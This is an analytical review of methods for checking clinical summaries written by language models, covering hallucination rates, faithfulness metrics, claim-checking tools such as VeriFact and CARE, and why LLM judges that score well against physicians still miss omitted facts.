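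*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, which turned hospital courses into discharge instructions for patients. Clinicians who did not know which system had written each text counted the errors. The table compares the prompted model with two trained versions.

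| Kind of error | Prompted only | Fine-tuned on clinicians' instructions | Trained with an error detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Unsupported procedure | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Unsupported medication | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Other unsupported detail | 10 | 16 | 3 |
| Contradicted fact | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 29 | 57 | 15 |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled the errors. The whole increase was in unsupported content, with no rise in contradictions of the source. This would be expected if the model had learned to add facts missing from its input but had not become worse at reading it. The less accurate text was also rated more fluent, with the average rising from 4.05 to 4.53 out of 5.

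The method in the last column trains the model without using clinicians' text as the target. A detector flags unsupported statements in the model's own summary, the model rewrites them, and further training teaches it to prefer the rewritten version to the original. This training removed two-thirds of the prompted model's unsupported details but none of its contradictions.

Adams's thesis reports the same weakness in Mistral and Zephyr, two open models from 2023. After fine-tuning on hospital courses, they were "highly prone to entity hallucinations" and left out important entities. Adams reduced both faults by using software to select important entities from the notes and having the model list which of them it would use in each sentence before writing it.

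### Rewriting the references before training

Discarding poorly supported references from MIMIC-III removes much of the training data, so Adams, Shing and colleagues rewrote them. No examples of unsupported sentences paired with corrections existed to train a program for this, so they had a BART model corrupt supported sentences by swapping in medical terms from similar sentences. A second BART model, the reviser, learned to restore the original sentence from the corrupted one and the matching notes.

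The reviser then wrote ten new versions of each of the 595,300 unsupported sentences, copying different amounts from the notes, and software kept the version with the highest BERTScore precision. In a variant, the software also penalised long copied passages. The team trained Longformer, a sequence-to-sequence model for long inputs, on each set of references.

| References used in training | Entities in the output that the notes lack | Supported reference entities in the output |
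|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| Poorly supported ones removed | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Unsupported sentences replaced with copied ones | 5.4% | 52.4% |
| Rewritten | 3.8% | 54.0% |
| Rewritten, with less copying | 5.6% | 57.1% |

With rewritten references, the model invented far less and covered more. The last column counts only reference entities that the notes contain, so guessing does not raise a model's score there.

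However, a sentence can be false even if its medical terms appear in the notes. The paper's main example of a successful revision is the sentence about Robitussin. The reviser removed both medicines and wrote: "When she arrived on the floor, she was on BiPAP and had a cough." Both medical terms are in the notes, but she was not on BiPAP (breathing support through a mask) when she arrived. According to the notes printed beside the sentence, the emergency team had taken her off it before the transfer, and she spent the night on ordinary oxygen.

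The only human check was also less favourable to rewriting than the automatic scores. One clinician rated summaries of ten stays from 1 to 5. Average consistency with the notes was 1.5 with the original references, 3.2 with the filtered ones and 3.5 with the rewritten ones that copied less from the notes. Filtering alone therefore achieved most of the improvement. Coherence fell from 3.5 to 2.7 with rewriting, possibly because the reviser worked on one sentence at a time.

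### A faithful summary loses points

Unsupported references distort scores as well as training. Suppose a reference hospital course has 100 words, 60 of which state facts from the notes. A model that reproduces exactly those 60 words has a ROUGE-L precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.60, which gives an F1 of 120/160, or 0.75. A second model writes the same 60 words and adds 40 guessed words, 20 of which match the reference in the right order. Its F1 is 160/200, or 0.80, which is higher even though the notes support none of what it added.

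The same arithmetic shows when guessing pays. If a model adds k words and h of them lengthen the matching series, F1 rises whenever:

h / k > F1 / 2

At an F1 of 0.30, only a little over 15% of the added words have to match, and stock phrases such as "discharged in stable condition" could easily account for those matches.

This may be why ROUGE-L followed agreement on unsupported facts more closely than agreement on supported ones in Dua and colleagues' study. They found the same pattern in all four models they tested. Their alternative is to score the two kinds of fact separately:

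overlap = M / (R + G − M)

For supported facts, R is the number in the doctors' summaries and G is the number in the model's. M is the average of the match counts in the two directions, because the program may split the same content into more facts in one text than in the other. For Llama-3.3-70B, R is 6,301 and G is 6,814. The model's summaries covered 2,091 of the doctors' supported facts, and the doctors' summaries covered 3,240 of the model's, so M is 2,665.5 and the overlap is 0.26. The same calculation gives an overlap of 0.02 for unsupported facts.

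The counts also distinguish two kinds of omission that a single score would combine. Llama left out 26,705 of the doctors' facts that the notes did not support, which it could hardly have known, and 4,210 that the notes did support, which it could have included. It added 3,574 supported facts that the doctors had not mentioned. Some of these may be useful to the next doctor, but ROUGE-L penalises them as it does invented facts. About a third of the facts Llama wrote were counted as unsupported, though the rule is strict and one wrong detail is enough for a fact to fail.

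### Comparing the summary with the notes

Faithfulness metrics compare each sentence of a summary with the notes instead of with a reference summary. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, tested several of these metrics against clinicians' judgements. A Longformer model trained on Columbia's hospital courses summarised 29 stays of patients with HIV. Six clinicians then checked the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and plans in the summaries' 245 sentences.

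They found a mistake in 18% of these elements. Of all the elements, 11% had an incorrect detail, 4% were not in the notes, and 3% were misleading because they lacked a detail. The clinicians judged 57% of the incorrect details serious enough to affect the patient's treatment. The table shows how strongly each metric correlated with the share of mistaken elements in a sentence.

| Metric | How it works | Correlation |
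|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A model judges whether the notes imply the sentence | 0.453 |
| Copying | Share of the sentence's words that come from the notes | 0.457 |
| BERTScore precision | Similarity of token vectors | 0.482 |
| BARTScore | Probability that BART gives the sentence, given the notes | 0.539 |
| Distilled metric | A model trained to imitate an average of several metrics | 0.564 |

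These correlations are stronger than any metric's for ChatGPT's diagnosis lists, although the texts and the type of correlation differ. But counting copied words did about as well as the entailment model, and copying doesn't guarantee accuracy. For example, Longformer copied a recommendation to rest from an earlier note, although the patient was gravely ill by discharge.

The metrics also did worse on reworded text. For the quarter of sentences with the least copying, BARTScore's correlation was only 0.30, or 0.43 after training on clinical text. Summaries from models that paraphrase more than this Longformer did would probably be harder to grade. Every metric was poor at detecting missing details.

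Metrics performed worse when given more of the record. The average correlation was 0.46 when software selected about one matching sentence from the notes, but 0.09 when each metric was given as much of the record as it could take. A checker therefore needs a search step that finds the right evidence.

### Checking one claim at a time

VeriFact combines such a search with a language model that checks claims one at a time. Llama 3.1 70B splits both the summary and the patient's notes into statements that each make one claim. For each claim in the summary, the software retrieves the most relevant statements from the notes, with the time and type of the note they came from. Llama then labels the claim Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed.

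In one example, a model summarised the stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact split the summary into 30 claims and marked 27 as supported. The summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason doctors put him on a ventilator, but according to the nursing notes, they did so for a procedure and took him off it shortly afterwards. A search for the word "intubated" would have missed this error because only the cause was wrong.

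The distinction between Not Supported and Not Addressed is less clear. VeriFact marked a history of cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle) as Not Supported and vomiting as Not Addressed, but its explanation for both was that the retrieved facts did not mention them.

To test the system, Chung and colleagues collected 13,290 statements from hospital courses written for 100 MIMIC-III patients, some by the original doctors and some by a language model. Three clinicians labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total. They agreed on 88.5% of labels for statements from the model's text but only 73.3% for statements from the doctors' text, which drew on sources outside the notes.

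Agreement was far lower, at 34%, on possible errors, meaning claims from the model's text that at least one clinician had labelled Not Supported. When one of three clinicians disagrees with the other two, one pair in three agrees, so 34% is about what lone objections would produce. The clinicians labelled separately, and one who saw an error was usually the only one to mark it.

VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' settled labels up to 92.7% of the time, while clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. Chung and colleagues suggest from this that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, but the second figure doesn't measure agreement with the settled labels. If there were only two labels and each clinician was independently right with probability p, two clinicians would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 88.5% when p is about 94%. The average clinician would then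 be slightly more accurate than VeriFact.

### Why checking claims cannot find an omission

A claim checker checks only the claims in a summary, so it can't detect a missing diagnosis. For the man with the GI bleed, the one-item list "metastatic rectal cancer" would score 100%. Deleting doubtful claims can only help such a score, even if some of them were true and important. Language models used as judges can also miss omissions.

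To find omissions, a checker must first establish what the summary should contain. Dua and colleagues started from the doctor's summary and kept only the facts that the notes supported, which depends on the doctor having mentioned everything important. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) started from the source text and labeled each sentence for whether it belongs in a good summary and whether the summary covers it. An important sentence that the summary does not cover is an omission. A third label records whether the source supports each sentence of the summary.

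GPT-5 assigned these labels, using the human-written summary as a guide to importance. Two clinicians labelled a sample that included 16 hospital-course documents from MIMIC-IV. In those 16 documents, GPT-5 labelled 574 of 1,808 source sentences as important and 279 of those as missing from Llama's summaries. Its omission labels had an average F1 of 0.80 against the clinicians' labels, close to the 0.85 between the two clinicians.

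The two clinicians agreed less on which sentences were unsupported. One marked 12 and the other marked 6, but they had only 4 in common. The paper's main result, an F1 of 0.97 for GPT-5's support labels, looks much better because it mostly reflects agreement on supported sentences.

### What CARE guarantees

CARE is a warning system for the doctor who reviews a draft. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, scores each summary sentence for support, and the software flags sentences at or below a threshold. A low threshold misses errors, while a high one flags nearly everything. Bedi and colleagues choose the lowest threshold that satisfies:

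(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of labelled documents used to set the threshold, and k is how many of them contain at least one unsupported sentence that the software did not flag. With n = 350 and α = 0.15, k can be at most 51. If new documents come from the same population, the probability that one contains an unsupported sentence that the software does not flag is then at most 15% on average.

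To reveal omissions, the software shows the reader source sentences that score above one threshold for importance and below another for coverage. It guarantees that, on average, at most 15% of a document's omissions stay hidden. This guarantee holds with 95% confidence over the choice of documents used to set the thresholds. In the hospital-course test documents, an average of 10.4% of omissions stayed hidden.

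These are averages over many patients, and the risk for one patient or one group may be much higher. In 56% to 94% of the long documents, at least one omission stayed hidden. The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels being correct, and a hospital with different notes would have to set the thresholds again. When Bedi and colleagues used the clinicians' labels for the 16 hospital courses, the share of hidden omissions was still about 10%, but they had also used most of those documents to set the thresholds.

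The guarantee also does not limit how much the reader has to read. Software that showed the whole record would satisfy it, and CARE displayed an average of 71 source sentences for each hospital course, or 62% of the source.

In a small trial with 75 reviews by three clinicians, clinicians working alone highlighted 50.4% of omissions, while clinicians and CARE together highlighted 79.0%. The time per review stayed at about 11 minutes. But the 79.0% includes omissions that CARE displayed and the clinician may have ignored. Clinicians using the tool highlighted 60.3% themselves, which was not a significant improvement (p = 0.08). In an automated check, their edits reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the tool.

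## Language models as graders of clinical summaries

A researcher can give a language model the form that physicians use to grade summaries and ask it for the scores, instead of checking each claim in a summary separately. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested several of these LLM judges. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, agreed well with physicians and took seconds, compared with ten minutes for the physicians. But when other researchers removed a single fact from a note and asked judges to grade it, most judges did little better than chance.

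### The PDSQI-9 form

The judges filled in the PDSQI-9, a form for grading summaries that language models write from several notes. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), seven physicians tested the form on 200 summaries of patients' records at the University of Wisconsin's hospitals and clinics. Each summary covered three to five notes and was written for a doctor about to see the patient in clinic.

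The physicians rated eight qualities from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no for the ninth. The last column of the table shows Krippendorff's α, which measures agreement between individual raters, corrected for chance, and equals 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Item | What the physicians judged | α |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Each statement has a correct citation | 0.77 |
| Accurate | Each statement can be traced to the notes | 0.39 |
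| Thorough | Nothing relevant is missing | 0.42 |
| Useful | The content suits the doctor who will read it | 0.35 |
| Organized | The order and grouping make sense | 0.40 |
| Comprehensible | The language is clear | 0.15 |
| Succinct | There is no repetition | 0.66 |
| Synthesized | The summary draws findings together into a clinical picture | 0.31 |
| Stigmatizing | The language does not demean the patient | yes or no |

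The score for Thorough depends on what a summary omits. A summary gets 5 if nothing is missing, 4 if it lacks only details that would be useful to know, 3 if it lacks one fact that could change the patient's care, and 1 if it lacks more than one such fact. For example, a specialist's advice that the family doctor arrange a bone scan could change the patient's care, because the family doctor has to act on it. If the specialist has already ordered the scan, the order is only useful for the family doctor to know about.

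The physicians agreed much less about omissions than about citations, which are easy to see. When the notes were longer, they gave lower Thorough scores and disagreed more about them.

The team deliberately made some of the summaries bad to test the whole scale. Half came from two small open models instructed only to make mistakes, such as omitting or inventing details. This wide range of quality makes agreement easier to reach than it was for ChatGPT's diagnosis lists.

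### What an agreement of 0.818 means

Croxford and colleagues kept 40 of the 200 summaries for testing. They ran each judge seven times, took the median of its seven scores for each item, and compared it with the median of the physicians' scores. Their measure was an intraclass correlation (ICC) in this form:

ICC = (B − E) / B

B measures how much the average of the judge's and physicians' scores varies from one graded item to the next. E measures the disagreement that remains after removing any constant difference between the two. If the judge and the physicians always differ by the same amount, E is 0 and the ICC is 1.

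With five graded examples in its prompt, o3-mini reached an ICC of 0.818. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it answers, reached 0.730 at best, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B only 0.332. When several copies of o3-mini discussed the scores, the ICC fell to 0.768. In one case, two copies agreed on a score of 5 for a summary's organisation, and the copy in charge accepted it. A single o3-mini identified an event placed at the wrong time and gave the summary 3, as the physicians had.

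An ICC of 0.818 suggests closer agreement than there was between any two individual scores, because this version of the ICC measures the reliability of the average of the two sets of scores. If one set has reliability r, the average has reliability 2r/(1 + r), so 0.818 corresponds to an r of 0.69. Each set was also already a median of several scores, which removes some random error.

The measure also does not account for leniency. If physicians gave four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a judge gave them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the ICC would be 1. Croxford and colleagues found that o3-mini's scores typically matched the physicians' or were one point higher. On Thorough, one point can separate a summary that lacks a fact the doctor must act on from one that lacks only useful details.

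One evaluation took o3-mini 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, while a physician took about 600 seconds at an estimated cost of $50. Even seven o3-mini runs in a row would take less than three minutes.

The team also tested the judges on 31 ProbSum outputs, with 792 scores on the rubric from its 2024 study of ChatGPT's diagnosis lists. O3-mini again had the highest ICC, 0.710. The comparison was fair because the prompt included the same material the human graders had: the note, the model's output and the reference list. But a hospital checking a new problem list has no reference list, so the result does not show how well o3-mini would grade a list from the note alone.

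*Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* also reports that language models closely reproduced clinicians' grades for the overall quality of discharge summaries. The models did less well on the section about medication changes. The paper suggests that the more than twenty reviewers may have judged this section less consistently.

### Notes with one fact removed

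*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language-model judge can detect a particular missing fact. It used notes of the kind that an AI scribe drafts from a recorded consultation, rather than intensive-care notes. The consultations were mock, simulated or scripted visits to general practitioners and clinics.

The team first needed notes known to be complete. It could not use the clinicians' notes as written, because a strict audit by a language model found at least one important discrepancy with the transcript in each of the 98 notes. The most common discrepancy was a missing fact. The team therefore had models list the facts in each transcript and correct the note to match.

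The researchers made flawed copies of each corrected note, the "clean twin", with a single error in each copy. In 293 copies a fact was missing, and in 202 a statement had been added or altered. Removing a fact completely was difficult because the same fact often appears more than once in a note. In 44% of attempts, the edited note failed a check, mostly because the fact was still there or the text no longer read naturally.

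The judge scored the flawed note and its clean twin separately, without knowing that they were a pair. The team then calculated:

paired score = share of pairs where the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties

A judge that ignored the error would average 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. The team tested eight designs, which combined three choices: whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the software asked it once or asked it eight times and combined the answers.

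| Judge design | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only, 0–10, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only, 0–10, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
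| Completeness too, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Completeness too, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Completeness too, 0–10, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Completeness too, 0–10, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The paired scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. On omissions, the best design gave the flawed note a lower score in 43% of pairs, the same score in 41%, and a higher score in 16%. Ties count as half, so its paired score is 0.43 + 0.205, or about 0.63.

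Even this overstates how useful the judge would be, because a hospital has only one note and no error-free version to compare it with. The last two columns show the judge's results without that comparison. When asked a yes-or-no question about completeness, the judge flagged about 40% of notes with an omission, but also almost a third of the complete ones.

Fox and colleagues' explanation is that the judge can check an added statement against the transcript, while an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. Physicians may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates, about a quarter to a third of each.

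The judge in the table was GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off to keep costs down. On a smaller set of 151 pairs, high reasoning effort raised one design's paired score for omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. It also raised the scores for added and altered content, so the gap between those scores and the omission score remained. A Gemini model with minimal reasoning had a similar gap, scoring 0.95 to 0.96 for added or altered content and 0.55 to 0.68 for omissions.

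### Checking the facts one by one

Fox and colleagues could detect some of the missing facts once they split the task into steps. In their pipeline, one model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. A third checks whether each fact is in the note. The software then flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

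A simpler version without the grading step had a paired score of 0.786 for omissions on the set of 151 pairs. Most of the improvement came from asking for a separate answer about each fact. Giving the ordinary judge a list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised the result only from 0.570 to 0.634.

How the software combines those answers also affects how many omissions it catches. A typical list had about 38 facts, so missing one reduces coverage, the share of facts included, by only about 2.6 percentage points. Average coverage was 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission, too close for a threshold to separate them well. At the same false-alarm rate, a coverage threshold caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

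The pipeline flagged 24.6% of the 293 notes with an omission, 39.7% of the subset that lacked a critical fact, and 2.7% of the clean notes. A single long prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check them, run with high reasoning effort, caught more omissions (36.9%) but also flagged more clean notes (6.2%). The single prompt cost about a tenth as much per note when each consultation had one note, but it indicates an omission only through a low score, whereas the pipeline identifies the missing fact.

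A physician then reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judge designs disagreed. The physician did not know which system had given which answer, or whether anyone had edited the note, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. If the physician had chosen at random, the probability of choosing the same system all ten times would be 2/2¹⁰, or 0.002. The missing facts included an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin and a positive Murphy's sign, a tenderness that suggests an inflamed gallbladder.

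This is useful support, but it covers only ten disagreements, and the physician was an author who had helped design the study. The team also develops evaluation software commercially. In a second check, the same physician graded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's alarm. Without extra context, the physician called only one critical, although all ten seemed clinically important.

### Where the pipeline failed

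The pipeline missed all 57 omissions where a second full statement of the fact remained elsewhere in the note. An allergy might be missing from the allergy section but still appear in the plan as the reason the doctor avoided a drug. A doctor who looks only under "Allergies" will not find it. In 55 of 61 pairs of this kind, the surviving statement was under a different heading. A six-item problem list has little room for repetition, so this failure matters more for long notes and hospital courses.

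The pipeline is also poor at finding invented facts, because it checks whether the transcript's facts are in the note but doesn't check the source of the note's other statements. In a small test with ten invented facts, its coverage score usually ranked the note containing the invented fact above the same note without it. A hospital would need a separate check for unsupported statements.

The pipeline raised more false alarms on real scribe notes. Fox and colleagues ran it on 261 notes from three commercial products. It flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those in which an earlier review had found no error. Some flags in the second group may have been correct, since the earlier review could have missed omissions. The pipeline named the confirmed missing fact in 34 of the 45 flagged notes that had a confirmed omission, according to an automatic comparison of the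 wording.

### Why a judge can agree with physicians and miss omissions

The two studies measured different abilities. Croxford and colleagues measured whether a judge's scores rise and fall with the physicians' on eight qualities, only one of which is about omission. Their figure of 0.818 seems to combine all eight, because its confidence interval is about as narrow as expected from roughly 300 scores. Scoring 40 summaries on eight qualities gives 320.

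If a judge matched the physicians perfectly on seven items but gave every summary the same average score for Thorough, the ICC would still be about 0.97, assuming the physicians' scores have the same average and spread on every item. O3-mini probably detected omissions better than this, since Croxford and colleagues report that reasoning models did better than others on Thorough. But the combined ICC doesn't show how often it detected a missing diagnosis.

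The physicians' scores also don't reliably show what was missing. If a physician and the judge both overlooked an omission in a long record, this counted as agreement in the study. Fox and colleagues knew which fact was missing because they had removed it. Their flawed notes were otherwise good, whereas many of Croxford and colleagues' summaries came from models instructed to make mistakes, and a summary that leaves out half the record is easier to recognise than one that leaves out an allergy.

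The reference list may explain part of the ProbSum result. With the list in the prompt, o3-mini could look for each reference problem in the model's output, much as the pipeline looks for each fact. For the 72-year-old man with the GI bleed, it would only have to find that "acute renal failure" was on the reference list but missing from the output. Without the list, it would first have to infer from the note that his kidneys were failing.

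### When a judge counts an inference as an invention

Judges can also make the opposite error and flag diagnoses that a model has correctly inferred. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges on notes that a language model wrote for 100 consultations. The strict judge treated any claim not stated in the conversation as a hallucination. The second accepted paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences, and could look up terms in medical vocabularies. On average, the strict judge flagged 35.2% of claims, the second 9.1%, and human annotators 10.4%.

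One patient had burning pain in the upper stomach after meals and had taken ibuprofen daily for six months. His doctor stopped the ibuprofen, prescribed a drug to reduce stomach acid, and ordered a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers, but never named a diagnosis. The table shows how the two judges treated some of the claims.

| Claim | Basis in the conversation | Strict judge | Second judge |
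|---|---|---|---|
| Takes lisinopril | He named the brand, Zestril | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Postprandial pain | He had pain after eating | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Peptic ulcer disease | Symptoms, ibuprofen and the test | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Consider a referral if symptoms persist | The doctor planned only a follow-up visit | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Allergic to sulfonamides | He reported only a penicillin allergy | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

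The strict judge was clearly wrong about the first two claims, which only change the wording. The ulcer is harder to judge. It is a sensible suspicion, but the note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" without "possible" or "suspected", although the doctor was still waiting for tests. This could be a mislabelled problem with the wrong status under the definitions used here. Under Fox and colleagues' severity rubric, turning a tentative diagnosis into a definite one is a critical error.

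The second judge may also have been too lenient about the referral. It accepted the claim because guidelines recommend a referral in such cases, but a note should record what this doctor planned. Physicians in the scribe pilot counted a similar addition, about a transfusion, as an error.

Some details in the example note have even less support. The note gives the patient's smoking history as 15 pack-years, equivalent to a pack a day for 15 years, but he had said only that he smoked for about 15 years. The paper's table of claims leaves out the pack-years figure but includes a sulfonamide allergy that is not in the printed note, so the example is weak evidence that the second judge catches the errors models actually make.

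Vachhani and colleagues compare average rates but do not report how often the second judge and the annotators flagged the same claim, so the close match between 9.1% and 10.4% does not prove that the judge was right. If a note had 50 claims and the judge and the annotators each flagged five, their rates would be identical even if they had flagged different claims. Vachhani and colleagues changed the instructions and added the medical vocabularies at the same time, so the effect of each is unclear. They work for a company that makes clinical documentation software and benefits from a lower hallucination rate.

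The hallucination rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1% only because the grading changed, since the notes were the same. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge's rule for inferences.

### Inferred diagnoses on problem lists

The rule matters especially for problem lists because Gao and colleagues estimate that about half of the concepts in ProbSum's reference lists are not in the Subjective and Assessment parts of the notes. A strict judge given only those parts could mark many correct diagnoses as invented. Even if it were also given the laboratory values, it would still reject a diagnosis of anaemia based on a low haemoglobin if it required the word "anaemia" to appear beside the result.

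A lenient judge could make the opposite mistake and, for the 72-year-old man, accept sepsis as readily as acute renal failure. The 2024 rubric's question about whether a diagnosis is plausible allows the same mistake, since a plausible diagnosis can be wrong.

The PDSQI-9 covers traceable facts under Accurate and clinical reasoning under Synthesized, but the same entry can gain on one item and lose on the other. If a model infers anaemia from a haemoglobin value, one physician might credit the reasoning while another deducts a point because the notes never state the diagnosis. The physicians also had to decide whether each summary called for synthesis, and they were unanimous for only 8.5% of 117 summaries.

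A more informative grade would record whether each problem is stated in the notes, can be inferred from specific evidence, or is unsupported. For anaemia, the judge could cite the haemoglobin value for a physician to check. For sepsis, it would have to cite the temperature and pulse, and the physician could see how little evidence there was. The grade should also record each problem's status, so that "possible sepsis" and "sepsis" do not count as the same entry.

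Training a model with a strict judge could make its lists less complete. The model would learn that omitting anaemia is safer than inferring it, and an ordinary judge would seldom detect the omission. Fox and colleagues' pipeline would not necessarily solve this, because it starts from a list of facts in the source text. If the source gives only a haemoglobin value, the pipeline's first model must infer anaemia before the pipeline can detect that the diagnosis is missing.
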